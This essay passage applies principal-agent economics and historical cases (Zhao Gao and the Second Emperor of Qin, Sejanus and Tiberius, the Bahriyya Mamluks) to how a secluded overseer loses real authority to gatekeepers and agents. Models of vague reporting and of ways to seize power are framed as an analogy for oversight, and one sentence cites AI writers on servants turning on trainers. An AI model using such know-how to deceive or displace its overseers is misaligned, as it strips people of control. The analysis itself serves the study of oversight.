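Han Fei's ruler punishes a minister whose results don't match what he proposed, and doesn't listen to explanations. A ruler who investigates the reasons for a failure may no longer want to punish it, and ministers who expect this will be less afraid of failing. Ignoring explanations still seems unfair to a minister who has had bad luck, and wasteful if he is good at his job.

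*Arm's Length Relationships* (Crémer, 1995) shows that a principal can be worse off when information about an agent's performance becomes cheaper to obtain. Better information can make it harder for the principal to commit to a threat, because both parties may prefer to renegotiate when the time comes to carry it out. This weakens the agent's incentives.

An invented example, simpler than Crémer's own model, shows how this can happen. The ruler appoints a governor for one year and can keep or replace him for a second. Half of all candidates are capable, and each knows whether he is. In any year, the province delivers either its full tax of 100 gold or nothing. The chance of the full tax is:

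- 90% under a capable governor who works hard
- 40% under a capable governor who idles
- 20% under an incapable governor, whether or not he works

Working hard costs a governor 10 gold, and keeping the post for a second year is worth 50 gold to him. No governor works hard in the second year, because there is no third year to work for. The ruler can therefore expect 40 gold that year from a capable governor, 20 from an incapable one and 30 from a new appointee whose ability she doesn't know.

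She announces that she will dismiss any governor who fails to deliver the full tax in the first year.

Suppose the ruler lives close enough to her governors to know who is capable. A capable governor idles and the tax doesn't arrive. She can expect 40 gold next year if she keeps him and 30 if she dismisses him, so she keeps him. He foresaw this, so he had no reason to spend 10 gold on working hard.

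Now suppose she knows nothing about the governors and sees only the tax. A capable governor who works hard fails 10% of the time and an incapable one fails 80% of the time, so after a failure the chance that her governor is capable is only 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.40), or one in nine. She can expect about 22 gold from keeping him and 30 from a replacement, so she dismisses him. She would do so even if she suspected capable governors of idling, so her threat is now credible. A capable governor who works hard keeps his post 90% of the time, which is worth 45 − 10 = 35 gold to him. He works hard because he can expect only 20 from idling.

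| | **Ruler knows who is capable** | **Ruler sees only the tax** |
|---|---|---|
| **Capable governor in the first year** | Idles | Works hard |
| **Average tax, first year** | 30 | 55 |
| **Average tax, second year** | 35 | 33.5 |
| **Total** | 65 | 88.5 |

Ignorance costs her 1.5 gold in the second year, because there is a 5% chance that she dismisses a capable governor who was unlucky and a 10% chance that she keeps an incapable one who was lucky. The extra 25 gold in the first year easily makes up for this.

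She would do better to know whom she had appointed if the gap between a capable and an incapable governor in the second year were more than about 333 gold, instead of 20. The gap might be that large if an incapable governor were likely to lose the province to the neighbour. Not knowing also stops being an advantage if she can bind herself in some other way, such as a law that dismisses every governor who misses the full tax, whatever she knows about him.

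The ruler also can't get this protection just by deciding not to ask how good her governors are. A capable governor who has had a bad year will send her proof of his ability, and once she has read it she will want to keep him. She has to be unable to receive the proof, and the governors have to know this when they decide how hard to work, so a physical barrier works better than a resolution to ignore letters.

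Crémer's later paper, *Arm's length relationships without moral hazard* (2009), finds that distance can help even when hidden effort is not the problem. Cutting the flow of information between a principal and an agent can give the agent a stronger incentive to reveal what he privately knows.

### Raising the price of a bribe

If the ruler sends an inspector to the provinces instead of going herself, she has to worry that a governor will win him over. Tirole's 1986 article on collusion suggests that distance could help by making bribes more expensive.

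Suppose a governor has hidden 100 gold of tax. An inspector who finds it can bring the ruler proof or tell her that he found nothing. The governor would pay up to 100 gold for the inspector's silence. If the governor can easily pay him, the ruler has to offer more than 100 gold for the proof. That would use up everything she recovered, so she would gain nothing by sending him.

Now suppose the inspector is a stranger who stays for a week. The governor doesn't know whether to trust him, so he has to send the bribe through middlemen, who keep 60 of every 100 gold. The inspector can receive at most 40. A reward of 41 is enough to make him bring the proof, and the ruler keeps 59.

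Even if the stranger finds the hidden gold only half the time, the ruler gains about 29 gold per visit on average, compared with nothing from a resident who sees everything and can be bribed freely. Distance helps the ruler here as long as it hinders bribery more than inspection.

Like Tirole's model, this example assumes that an inspector can hide evidence but can't invent it. If he can invent it, a reward for finding hidden gold is dangerous, because he could demand money from an honest governor by threatening to accuse him. A distant ruler would find it hard to tell which of them was lying. The inspector must also believe that the reward will come from the ruler. If the secretary decides who gets paid, he controls reward, one of the two handles, and the inspector will report whatever suits the secretary.

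Han Fei's ban on conversation between ministers applies the same reasoning to people who don't inspect one another. Two ministers who can't talk will struggle to agree on what to hide for each other, and neither can be sure the other will keep his side of the bargain.

### Agents who can remove their principal

These models are mainly about agents who flatter, shirk, lobby or steal, and they leave out agents who might remove the principal. Tirole's engineer and worker can deceive the factory's owner, but they can't take the factory, because courts and police protect his property. Han Fei's ruler had nobody to appeal to if his ministers took the state.

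The economists' standard of success is also different. Milgrom and Roberts build on a theory from the economist Ronald Coase, and they describe its main tenet as the claim that economic activity tends to be organised to maximise the total wealth of everyone affected. A coup that transferred the throne without wasting anything would not count as a loss by that standard, though the ruler would consider it one.

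The advice changes if governors can revolt. Suppose a governor values a successful revolt at 500 gold and a failed one at −200. He needs one partner to defeat the palace guard, so his chance of success is the chance, p, that another governor joins him. He can then expect 500p − 200(1 − p) from marching on the capital. A governor who is sure of keeping his post, worth 50 gold, marches if p is above 36%. One who has just been dismissed has no post to lose and marches if p is above 29%.

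The threat of dismissal is the governors' only incentive in the example based on Crémer's paper, but carrying it out creates people with soldiers and less to lose. A ruler who knows her governors dismisses only incapable ones, while a ruler who sees only the tax occasionally dismisses a capable governor, who is presumably a more dangerous rebel.

Distance between the governors has the opposite effect. Two governors who can write freely to each other might each be 80% sure of the other's support. If every letter has to pass through the palace, a governor has to guess, and if he puts the chance of support at only 20%, he will not rebel even after he has been dismissed. The ban on ministers talking to one another is therefore the rule of Han Fei's that bears most directly on an armed seizure of power.

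Han Fei recommended more than distance to guard against that danger. *Wielding Power* also tells the ruler to keep his cities from growing too large and never to make anyone rich enough to turn against him. The ruler of the three provinces can't simply follow this advice, because she faces the guardianship dilemma.

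## Does an overseer who knows little still hold power?

Han Fei's ruler controls his ministers by comparing what they promised with what they delivered. Pines points out that this requires reliable information about the ministers' performance, and asks who could supply it except the officials Han Fei distrusted. If the ruler has to believe their reports, the officials who write them decide whom he rewards and punishes.

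The ruler of the three provinces can check some results without a report. She can count the tax gold when it arrives, but she can't see from her tower whether the northern governor has drilled his soldiers or whether a new dyke would survive a flood.

Han Fei's comparison also tests only whether a minister kept his word, and the minister chose what to promise. Suppose a governor knows that his province can deliver 100 gold. He promises 80, delivers 80 and keeps the other 20. To catch him, the ruler would need to know what the province could have paid. Han Fei's rule against exceeding a promise even gives the governor a reason not to send more.

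### The ruler who disappears

In a passage Pines quotes, Han Fei warns that a ruler who inspected every official in person would run out of time and strength, and that the officials would embellish whatever he looked at. His solution was for the ruler to rely on laws and fixed methods instead of his own abilities. Pines objects that someone would still have to tell the ruler whether the ministers had obeyed the laws.

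Pines suspects that Han Fei left this question open on purpose. Kings inherited their thrones, so most would be mediocre, and Han Fei wanted a system that worked under an average king. On this reading, he exalted the office of ruler while trying to keep the man who held it from interfering. Pines quotes the earlier scholar A. C. Graham, who observed that the ministers in this system have all the ideas and do all the work, and that an elementary computer could do the ruler's part. Graham wondered whether the ministers were the real rulers.

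In a few chapters, Han Fei seems to accept this outcome. He urges the ruler to give great power to officials who have mastered the techniques of government, such as Shang Yang, whose reforms turned Qin from a marginal state into a major power. He never explains why these officials would be less selfish than other officials. Pines thinks these chapters may be Han Fei's later reflections on the weaknesses of his theory, but admits that he can't prove it.

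Schneider, in *Where Hanfei Errs*, adds that a hidden ruler will struggle to keep the laws up to date. A tax that suited last year's harvests may ruin the province this year. A ruler who must not show interest in anything or ask for information can't tell which laws need changing. Even deciding where to look requires him to care about some things more than others, and Han Fei wants him to set aside his likes and dislikes. The ministers would probably propose the changes and the ruler would approve them.

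### How approval becomes a formality

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) shows how a principal can keep formal authority but lose real authority. In the model, a principal and an agent choose among several projects that look alike until someone investigates. The principal has probability E of learning what the projects are worth, and the agent has probability e.

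If the principal knows, she chooses her favourite project. If only the agent knows, he proposes his own favourite and she accepts it, because she might do worse by choosing for herself. If neither knows, they do nothing, because some projects are too harmful to risk choosing blindly.

Suppose the ruler wants to build a fort in the east. The best site is worth 1 to her. The site the eastern governor likes best, perhaps because it protects his own estates, is worth 0.5 to her on average. Leaving aside the cost of investigating, she can expect:

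benefit = E × 1 + (1 − E) × e × 0.5

If the governor has a 60% chance of learning about the sites, her own knowledge makes a large difference:

| | **Ruler informed 80% of the time** | **Ruler informed 10% of the time** |
|---|---|---|
| **Ruler chooses the site** | 80% | 10% |
| **Governor chooses the site** | 12% | 54% |
| **No fort** | 8% | 36% |
| **Ruler's expected benefit** | 0.86 | 0.37 |

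When the ruler knows little, the governor chooses the sites of about 84% of the forts built. The ruler's formal authority is still the same in both columns, because every order carries her seal and she could have refused any of them.

An overseer would find it hard to tell from her own records whether she still holds power. Aghion and Tirole warn that counting how often a superior overrules her subordinates can mislead, because subordinates don't propose what they expect her to reject. They suggest also looking at who benefits from the decisions and whom people in the organisation try to please, much as Han Fei looked at whose gates were crowded with visitors.

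The governor may also prefer to keep her ignorant. Suppose he has maps that would make it easier for her to investigate the sites. Let β be the benefit he gets from her favourite site, as a fraction of what he gets from his own. Aghion and Tirole show that he gives her the maps only if β is greater than e. If β is 0.5 and e is 0.6, he keeps them, because whenever the maps allowed her to decide, he would get 0.5 for certain instead of the 0.6 he could expect if she remained ignorant.

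If the ruler gave her governor the formal right to choose the site, he would be happy to share the maps, because he would choose whenever he knew which site to pick and her knowledge would help him when he didn't. A ruler who keeps the final say may therefore learn less from her governors than one who gives it away.

### Agents who work harder when left alone

The calculation above assumes that the governor investigates equally hard whatever the ruler does. Aghion and Tirole argue that he would work harder if she overruled him less often, because he would be more likely to get the site he wanted. If b is his benefit from his favourite site and g(e) is what his effort costs him, he works until:

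g′(e) = (1 − E) b

The right-hand side falls as the ruler becomes better informed. Suppose b is 1 and the governor's effort costs e²/2, so that e = 1 − E. The governor then learns about the sites 20% of the time if the ruler is informed 80% of the time, and 90% of the time if the ruler is informed 10% of the time.

| **Ruler's expected benefit** | **Informed 80% of the time** | **Informed 10% of the time** |
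|---|---|---|
| **Governor's favourite is worth 0.5 to her** | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| **Governor's favourite is worth 0.9 to her** | 0.84 | 0.83 |

When the governor's favourite is worth only half as much to her as her own, his extra effort makes up for some of her ignorance but far from all of it. When it is worth 0.9, her ignorance hurts her very little. She would even do better by never learning anything, since the governor would then always investigate and she would get 0.9 without the effort of finding out for herself.

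So this defence of ignorance works best when agents want nearly the same things as their principal. It applies much less well to a ruler who hides from her governors because they might overthrow her.

It also applies to finding good ideas rather than preventing known wrongs. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with models of monitoring, in which both sides know in advance what the agent mustn't do, such as embezzle money or cheat on taxes. In those models, more checking by the principal always improves the agent's behaviour. Marching on the capital is also a known wrong, so the ruler has no reason to know less about where her governors are sending their soldiers, even if she might benefit from knowing less about where they want to build forts.

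Leaving agents alone can help, but only if they believe the principal will keep doing it. Aghion and Tirole find that a firm should give a superior more subordinates than she can comfortably supervise, because they then know she is too busy to overrule them often. A promise to spend her time elsewhere wouldn't convince them. A closed palace could have the same effect as overwork if the ruler couldn't easily leave it.

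### The power to say no

An uninformed ruler in this model always accepts the governor's proposal because even a site she dislikes is better for her than no fort. Suppose instead that half of his favourite sites are worth 1 to her, and the other half are worth −2 because he could hold forts there against her. His proposals are then worth −0.5 to her on average, so she refuses them all when she is uninformed. The governor no longer has real authority over the forts. But if the ruler is informed only 10% of the time, she builds very few forts and her expected benefit is only 0.1.

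Aghion and Tirole note that a principal in this situation can do better than refuse everything. If the governor can prove that a site isn't harmful, the principal can accept proposals that come with proof and reject the rest. So an overseer who knows very little can still have some power over agents who need her permission.

Whether an overseer who knows little still holds power depends on two conditions. Doing nothing has to be tolerable, which it isn't when a neighbour is invading. The agents must also have evidence the overseer can verify. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains that most economic theories of direct communication assume either that people can withhold information but not lie, or that they can say anything. A ruler who has only letters to go on is closer to the second case.

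### Why reports become vague

Economists call communication "cheap talk" if the players' preferences don't depend directly on the signals (Sobel 2007, *Signaling Games*). If a governor writes that there are 500 bandits when there are really 300, his letter affects him only through what the ruler does after reading it.

Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied how much a better-informed sender will reveal. They found that, in equilibrium, the sender effectively reports only which of several ranges contains the truth. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected the proof that such equilibria exist but confirmed the theorem.

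A simple version of their model shows why this happens. Suppose the north has anywhere from 0 to 1,000 bandits, with every number equally likely. The ruler wants to send one soldier for each bandit. The governor always wants 100 more than that, and both know this.

If she believed exact numbers, a governor with 300 bandits would report 400. She would learn to subtract 100, and he would then report 500, so no exact number can remain believable. But he can credibly tell her whether there are "few" bandits, meaning fewer than 300, or "many", meaning more. She then matches her soldiers to the middle of the range he reports, sending 150 for few and 650 for many.

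A governor facing exactly 300 bandits wants 400 soldiers. He gets 150 if he reports "few" and 650 if he reports "many". Both differ from what he wants by 250, so he has no preference between the two reports. With fewer bandits he prefers to say "few", and with more he prefers "many". He therefore has no reason to lie, although his report leaves out most of what he knows.

If he wanted only 20 soldiers too many, he could credibly distinguish five ranges, the narrowest from 0 to 40 and the widest from 640 to 1,000. High numbers are less precise because he has a reason to exaggerate. If he wanted at least 250 too many, no report could be credible, and she would send 500 soldiers whatever he wrote. Sobel calls this a babbling equilibrium, in which the message doesn't depend on the truth and the reader ignores it.

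This vagueness hurts the governor too. Sobel and Crawford show, under further assumptions, that before he learns the number of bandits, both he and the ruler would prefer the equilibrium with the most ranges. But once he knows the number, he can't convince her that he is telling the truth.

Laboratory evidence broadly supports this. In *An experimental study of strategic information transmission*, messages became less informative as the two sides' preferences diverged. Participants didn't behave exactly as the most informative equilibrium predicts, but the sets of messages they used were similar to the predicted ones.

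An overseer can't always solve the problem by gathering information of her own. Moreno de Barreda (2010), in *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, finds that an expert's reports may become less informative when the decision-maker has private information. The ruler's governors might therefore write vaguer letters if she has a tower to watch from, which would offset some of what she learned by looking for herself.

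### When it is better to let the agent decide

If reports are vague, the ruler could stop asking for them and let the governor choose how many soldiers to send. The governor would send too many, but he would use everything he knows. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, finds that a principal should prefer delegating the decision to asking for reports, unless the conflict of interest is too large relative to her uncertainty.

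The bandit example illustrates both parts of this result. The table shows the ruler's typical error, in soldiers, as the square root of the average squared error.

| **Soldiers the governor wants beyond what she would send** | **Ranges he can credibly report** | **Error if she asks and decides** | **Error if he decides** |
|---|---|---|---|
| **20** | 5 | 81 | 20 |
| **100** | 2 | 176 | 100 |
| **200** | 2 | 247 | 200 |
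| **350** | 1 | 289 | 350 |

Letting him decide is better until he wants about 289 soldiers too many. Beyond that, she should ignore him and send 500.

Now suppose she knows that there are between 400 and 600 bandits. If she sends 500 soldiers without asking anyone, her typical error is only 58. It would now be a mistake to leave the decision to a governor who wants 100 soldiers too many.

This complicates the case for isolation, because an overseer who cuts herself off becomes more uncertain and so has more reason to hand decisions to the agents she is hiding from. But the governor in this example can only do harm by sending too many soldiers against the bandits, not by turning them against the ruler. If he could turn them against her, the error in the last column would understate the harm delegation might do her, and she might accept worse decisions to avoid strengthening him.

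A ruler might try to protect herself by letting her governor decide but keeping a veto. Dessein finds that a veto typically makes the principal worse off, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. A governor who faces a veto may propose only what the ruler is likely to approve, like the adviser in Che and colleagues' model. But usurpation is an extreme conflict, so a ruler who fears it has more reason to keep a veto than an ordinary manager does.

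Dessein also identifies cases in which a principal should delegate to an intermediary instead. Aghion and Tirole similarly suggest that company owners might let managers decide on layoffs because the managers' interests lie between those of the owners and the workers.

An intermediary can also give the principal a reason to keep the decision. In *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy*, a minister hears from a junior official through a senior one who filters the reports. If the two officials have opposite biases, the filtering can make the reports more useful. For some degrees of disagreement, the minister then does better by listening than by delegating, contrary to Dessein's result. A secretary who hates spending money on soldiers might correct for a governor who always wants more of them, provided the secretary doesn't want the ruler's power for himself.

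### Noticing, deciding and acting

To stop a governor who is planning a revolt, the ruler has to notice the plan, decide to intervene and get her order carried out. If she fails at any of these steps, it doesn't matter how well she does at the others.

Isolation affects an overseer's ability to notice problems, decide what to do and act in different ways. Keeping petitioners away mainly helps with deciding, because it limits persuasion and favours. But the same isolation can block the reports the overseer needs to notice problems and delay the commands it needs to act.

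Suppose a ruler who often meets her governors would notice 90% of dangerous plans. Because the governors sometimes persuade her, she would make the right decision about only 60% of the plans she noticed. She would get 90% of her orders carried out in time. Her chance of stopping a dangerous plan would then be about 49% (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.9).

If the overseer moves to a closed palace, she makes the right decision 95% of the time but notices only 40% of the plans. Her chance of stopping a plan falls to 34%, even though nobody influences her any more. Isolation would help her only if she still noticed more than about 57% of the plans. If the closed palace also delayed her messengers, so that only 70% of her orders arrived in time, she would need to notice about 73%. These numbers are invented, but they show that we can't judge how safe an overseer is from her resistance to persuasion alone.

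Aghion and Tirole consider a superior who can start investigating only after receiving a proposal, and who loses some of its benefit by waiting. The more urgent the decision, the less she investigates and the more likely she is to approve the proposal. A governor could take advantage of this by sending his proposal at the last minute. But a governor whose proposal suited the ruler would have no reason to wait, so Aghion and Tirole suggest that a late proposal could be a warning sign and receive closer attention.

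An overseer can also make fewer decisions by letting agents act without permission and stopping them only if they do serious harm. Aghion and Tirole call this contingent delegation and compare it to impeachment, which can take power away from a president but has serious drawbacks. An isolated ruler would then depend more on noticing harm, which is what she does worst. The method also works better for correcting a badly placed fort than for stopping a revolt, because she may be unable to give orders once a revolt has succeeded.

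### The always/never dilemma

Getting an order carried out poses a further problem, which Feaver calls the "always/never" dilemma in the command of nuclear weapons. A government wants its weapons always to work when it gives a legitimate order and never to work otherwise. Measures that serve one aim often hinder the other.

A coded lock can stop a rogue officer from using a weapon, but it can also stop a loyal officer who has received a genuine order without the code. Requiring two people to act together prevents either from launching a weapon alone, but it also lets either block a lawful launch. If only one leader can give the order, an enemy might prevent any response by killing that leader or cutting communications. The government could let its commanders act by themselves if they lose contact, but it would then have to trust them not to misjudge the situation or abuse their authority.

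The ruler faces the same choice on a smaller scale. Suppose she keeps the northern army's weapons in a locked armoury and the only key in the palace. Without the lock, there is a 2% chance each year that the governor will use the weapons against her. The neighbour has a 5% chance of attacking each year, and in 10% of attacks the key will arrive too late to save the north. The lock therefore removes a 2% risk of revolt and adds a 0.5% risk of losing the north, so it is worth having unless losing the north would be more than four times as bad as a revolt.

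This changes if the ruler is hard to reach. Suppose the request for the key has to wait until the secretary opens the letters, so the key arrives too late in half of all attacks. The added risk then rises to 2.5%, and the lock does more harm than good even if losing the north is only as bad as a revolt.

She could give the captain of the palace guard a second key for emergencies. The north would then get its weapons sooner, but the captain would decide what counts as an emergency.

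## Who gained power when rulers withdrew from their officials?

A ruler who stops meeting most of her officials still needs a gatekeeper to bring her news and pass on her orders. In three well-known cases, from Qin China, imperial Rome and medieval Egypt, officials could not see their ruler. The cases ended very differently, and in Egypt armed strength mattered more than secrecy.

### The Second Emperor of Qin

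The king of Qin completed his conquest of the other Chinese states in 221 BCE and became the First Emperor. Eno (2010) describes in *The Qin Dynasty* how he began to hide in about 212 BCE. A magician had convinced him that an enemy's black magic was keeping him from the herbs of immortality, and that the magic would fail if he stayed hidden. He moved about on walled roads and raised walkways, and only a few high ministers and his eunuch attendants could see him.

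The First Emperor of Qin died on a tour of the east in 210 BCE. According to the historian Sima Qian, in the chapter translated as *The Emperor Dies, a State Secret*, he wrote a last letter under his own seal, telling his son Fusu to come to the capital. Zhao Gao, the supervisor of the palace carriages, still had the letter when the emperor died. Only Zhao Gao, the chief minister Li Si, a younger son called Huhai and a few eunuchs knew of the death.

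Fusu was close to Meng Tian, the most powerful general, who was on bad terms with Zhao and Li. So the plotters forged an edict that made Huhai the heir and a letter that ordered Fusu and Meng Tian to kill themselves. On the way home they kept taking food to the emperor's curtained carriage and loaded carts with fish to mask the smell of his body. Most of the court was already used to not seeing him, which probably helped the deception.

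Meng Tian suspected a forgery and urged Fusu to ask for confirmation. Fusu obeyed the order because he thought a son had no right to question it. Meng Tian later died in prison. Eno remarks that Qin's generals don't seem to have used their military prestige to gain influence at court. The throne faced unusually little danger from its soldiers, but the man who looked after the carriages was a threat to it.

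After Huhai became the Second Emperor, Zhao told him that he was young and might make mistakes in front of his ministers, and that an emperor's subjects should not see his face or hear his voice. Zhao's argument resembles Han Fei's advice that a ruler hide his abilities, although Han Fei had also warned about ministers who shut a ruler in. The emperor stayed in the inner palace and dealt with his ministers through Zhao. Even Li Si found it increasingly hard to see him. Qin also had an office of censors that could investigate any official and report directly to the emperor, but Eno finds little sign that it had much power.

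When a revolt broke out in the east in 209 BCE, Li Si wanted to bring troops back from the frontier at once, but Zhao called the rebels bandits and said a small force would be enough. The emperor was easier to deceive because he had punished an envoy who reported a rebellion. Later envoys told him that local officials were already catching the bandits, which pleased him. Zhao also persuaded him that Li Si was plotting to take the throne. Li Si sent a strongly worded protest, and the emperor had him imprisoned and executed.

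Zhao took over as chief minister and began to think about a coup, but he didn't know whether the other officials would go along. Sima Qian writes that Zhao presented the emperor with a deer and called it a horse. The emperor laughed and asked the people around him. Some kept quiet, some agreed with Zhao and some said it was a deer. Zhao then punished those who had called it a deer, and the rest were afraid of him from then on.

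Zhao was testing the officials, not the emperor. In the earlier example, a governor with a post to lose revolts only if he thinks his chance of support is above 36%. The deer let Zhao estimate his own chance of support, and the punishments raised it. Each official also saw that others would repeat an obvious lie rather than oppose Zhao. Sima Qian also tells the story with a different ending, in which the emperor concludes that his mind is failing and sends for a diviner. Although the emperor had seen the deer himself, he couldn't confirm what he saw because the people he could ask were afraid of Zhao.

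By 207 BCE the revolt had spread too far for Zhao to hide it. Eno writes that Zhao feared reports would reach the emperor and acted before they could. Zhao's men rushed past the palace guard, claiming to be chasing rebels, and cornered the emperor in a tower, where he killed himself. In Sima Qian's account, the emperor asks a eunuch before his death why nobody told him the truth sooner, and the eunuch answers that he would be dead if he had.

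Zhao now had complete control but no claim to the throne. He chose Ziying, a grandson of the First Emperor, as the next ruler and planned to murder him at the coronation. Ziying refused to come out for the ceremony and stabbed Zhao when he came to fetch him. Ziying surrendered to the rebels 46 days after taking the throne.

Some of this may be invented. Eno warns that Sima Qian's narrative of the First Emperor's reign exaggerates everything bad about it. *Framing the Qin collapse* (Tong 2021) compares Sima Qian's history with the *Zhao Zheng shu*, a text on bamboo strips that is probably older. Looters took the strips from a tomb, and some scholars have suspected a forgery, but Tong reports that closer examination supports their authenticity. In the *Zhao Zheng shu*, Huhai is the lawful heir. Zhao Gao has a small part, though he still murders Huhai, and it is a general who kills Zhao Gao,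 not Ziying as in Sima Qian's account.

In the bamboo text, the ministers Li Si and Ziying also manage to warn the Second Emperor. They address four speeches to him, and after each one the writer adds that he did not listen. If this version is closer to the truth, the emperor's main problem was that he refused good advice, and seeing more of his ministers might not have saved him. Tong argues that Sima Qian, or the father who worked on the history with him, probably edited one of these speeches to fit his own view of why Qin fell. They did not invent the deer story, because an earlier writer, Lu Jia, had already used it to urge rulers to stand firm against deceitful ministers.

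### Tiberius and Sejanus

The Roman emperor Tiberius left Rome in 26 CE, settled on the island of Capri the next year and never entered the city again. Sejanus commanded the Praetorian Guard, the emperor's own troops, and had gathered its scattered units into one camp at Rome. The historian Tacitus, writing almost a century later, claims that Sejanus had encouraged the emperor to leave, expecting to decide who could see him and to control most of his letters, since soldiers carried them.

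Tacitus doubted this explanation. Tiberius stayed away for another six years after Sejanus died, so Tacitus thought the emperor may have wanted to leave Rome anyway. Whoever had the idea, Sejanus benefited. He was the main link between Tiberius and the capital, and senators who wanted anything from the emperor had to please Sejanus first. Meanwhile, Tiberius exiled or imprisoned several members of his own family whom Sejanus had worked against.

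Sejanus didn't control every route to Capri. Antonia, the widow of Tiberius's brother, could reach the emperor without using Sejanus's soldiers. The historian Josephus writes that she learned of a plot and described it in a letter, which she gave to her most trusted slave to deliver. She wasn't a neutral informant, since her daughter-in-law was among the exiles.

Tiberius didn't reveal that he had changed his mind. Cassius Dio, who wrote the fullest surviving account, describes a series of confusing letters to Rome. Tiberius sometimes wrote that he was dying and sometimes that he was well and about to return, and he alternately praised and criticised Sejanus. When Sejanus asked to leave Rome for the region near Capri, Tiberius told him to stay because he would soon be in Rome himself.

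In October 31 CE, Tiberius secretly gave command of the guard to an officer called Macro and sent him to Rome with a letter for the Senate. Macro told Sejanus that the letter would give him new powers, and Sejanus hurried in to hear it. Macro then showed his commission to the guards outside, promised them money and sent them back to their camp. The city's night watch took their place around the building. The letter was long and began with other business, but at the end Tiberius ordered the arrest of Sejanus. Sejanus was dead by the end of the day.

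The distance that had given Sejanus his power also helped Tiberius destroy him. If they had met every day, Sejanus might have noticed a change in the emperor's manner or heard about it from a servant. Instead he had to rely on letters, in which Tiberius could write whatever he liked.

To remove Sejanus, Tiberius needed not only distance but also a second commander, a second armed force in the city, and guards who would accept a new master for money. He wasn't sure the plan would work, and he kept ships ready in case he had to flee. Macro then took over Sejanus's position and, according to one rumour that Tacitus reports, had the old emperor smothered in 37 CE.

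It is also uncertain whether Sejanus was planning to seize power. Most of what Tacitus wrote about 31 CE has not survived, and Dio lived almost two centuries later. The biographer Suetonius reports that Tiberius himself said he had Sejanus executed for persecuting the emperor's grandsons. If there was no plot, the story is about a ruler who, from a distance, could no longer tell whether his commander was loyal.

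### The dead sultan and his soldiers

Al-Salih Ayyub, the sultan of Egypt, distrusted his relatives and relied on Mamluks, soldiers he had bought as boys and trained for years. He housed about a thousand of them together on an island in the Nile, and they became known as the Bahriyya. Egypt had rules to stop Mamluks from founding dynasties. A Mamluk's sons were born free and could not become Mamluks, and his land went back to the state when he died. These rules cut the soldiers' ties to everyone else, but al-Salih left them free to talk to one another.

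He died in November 1249, while a French crusading army was invading. His widow, Shajar al-Durr, worked with a senior commander and a eunuch to hide his death and issue orders in his name. They sent for his son Turanshah, who was hundreds of miles away and arrived about three months later. By then the Bahriyya had played a decisive part in stopping the French advance, and in April the Egyptians captured the French king.

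Turanshah gave important posts to men he had brought with him and threatened to get rid of the senior Mamluks. On 2 May 1250, the Bahriyya Mamluks killed him. They made Shajar al-Durr ruler, then put one of their own commanders in charge, with a child from the old dynasty as nominal sultan for a while. Mamluks ruled Egypt until 1517. Some writers on AI treat the takeover as a precedent for servants turning on the people who trained them.

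The secrecy held the army together during an invasion and kept the throne open for Turanshah, the heir. In Qin, the people who hid an emperor's death used the time to replace his heir. Concealing a death gives a few people control of the succession for a few weeks or months, and how they use it depends on whom they want on the throne.

The secrecy about the previous sultan's death had ended by the time the Mamluks killed Turanshah. He had openly been sultan for about two months and lived in the same camp as his killers. The secrecy may have contributed indirectly to his killing, because it left a small group running the country for three months, in positions they didn't want to lose. But if Shajar al-Durr had announced the death at once, the Bahriyya would still have been the strongest force in Egypt and Turanshah would still have threatened them. Without the Bahriyya's military support,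 she and her allies would have had to accept whatever he decided.

This was therefore mainly a case of the guardianship dilemma. Turanshah might have gained from Tiberius's kind of secrecy, since he let the Mamluks know that he meant to remove them before he had other soldiers to do it. The Mamluk sultans then faced the same problem. There were 47 of them in 267 years, an average of less than six years each, and each new sultan tended to replace his predecessor's senior Mamluks with his own.

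### Depending on whoever guards the door

A ruler who stops seeing most of her officials depends more on those she still sees. Suppose ten officials see the ruler of the three provinces every week, and each would keep quiet about a lost battle for 50 gold. A governor who wanted to hide the battle from her would have to pay all ten, 500 gold in total, and the plan could fail if even one refused. If she saw only her secretary, the governor would have to pay only him, and the secretary could hide things of his own without paying anyone.

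This protects her even if the ten officials are dishonest, as long as they are willing to contradict one another, which rivals usually are. Li Si had his own interests, but he did tell the Second Emperor that the revolt was serious. Once Li Si was gone, nobody was left to contradict Zhao.

A gatekeeper also gains power over the people he keeps out, as did the secretary whom the governors lobbied over the salt tax. He can accuse a rival who has no way to answer, as Zhao did with Li Si. He doesn't need a high rank to do this, and Zhao began in charge of the carriages.

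But the gatekeeper still depends on the ruler, in whose name he gives orders, and he must block every message that could expose him. If someone outside the palace tries to reach the ruler once a month, with a 5% chance of getting through each time, the chance that at least one message arrives within two years is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%. Even an unreliable second route is therefore dangerous to a gatekeeper who wants to stay in place for years, and in Antonia's case one letter was enough.

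A gatekeeper who expects to be found out may strike first, as Zhao did when he could no longer hide the revolt. So a ruler who begins to doubt her secretary should keep her doubts private, and not summon him to explain himself, until she has someone else who can carry out her orders. Tiberius managed this, but the Second Emperor had nobody else to turn to.

### What such stories can prove

These cases show that a gatekeeper can take over from a secluded ruler, but not how often it happens, partly because of who wrote the histories. Tacitus and Dio were senators, and Tiberius had stopped meeting senators. Sima Qian served at court, where officials thought it their duty to criticise the emperor to his face. All three had reasons to think badly of a ruler who hid from people like them. For Turanshah, the problem is that many of the surviving accounts date from the rule of the Mamluks who killed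 him.

The selection of stories can mislead even if every story is true. Suppose 100 rulers withdraw from their officials and 100 don't, and officials take power from 20 in each group. A betrayal inside a closed palace makes a memorable story, while a quiet reign behind closed doors leaves little to write about. The surviving histories might then look like this:

| | **Withdrawn rulers** | **Accessible rulers** |
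|---|---|---|
| **Really lost power** | 20 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| **Surviving stories of rulers who lost power** | 16 | 10 |
| **Surviving stories of rulers who kept it** | 8 | 40 |
| **Share who lost power, judging by the stories** | 67% | 20% |

Someone who read all of these histories would conclude that withdrawing more than triples the danger, when in this example it makes no difference.

The histories can also err in the other direction because, like the count of murdered Chinese rulers, they can miss rulers who lost power but kept their thrones. The emperors of Japan kept their thrones for centuries while military rulers called shoguns governed in their name. If secretaries secretly made all the decisions for 30 of the 80 withdrawn rulers who seemed to keep power, the number who lost it would be 50, not 20.

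A fair comparison would include rulers who withdrew and were not displaced. The First Emperor of Qin kept his power for about two years in hiding and died of an illness, though the plotters then overturned his choice of heir. Tiberius is another example if we count only his last six years.

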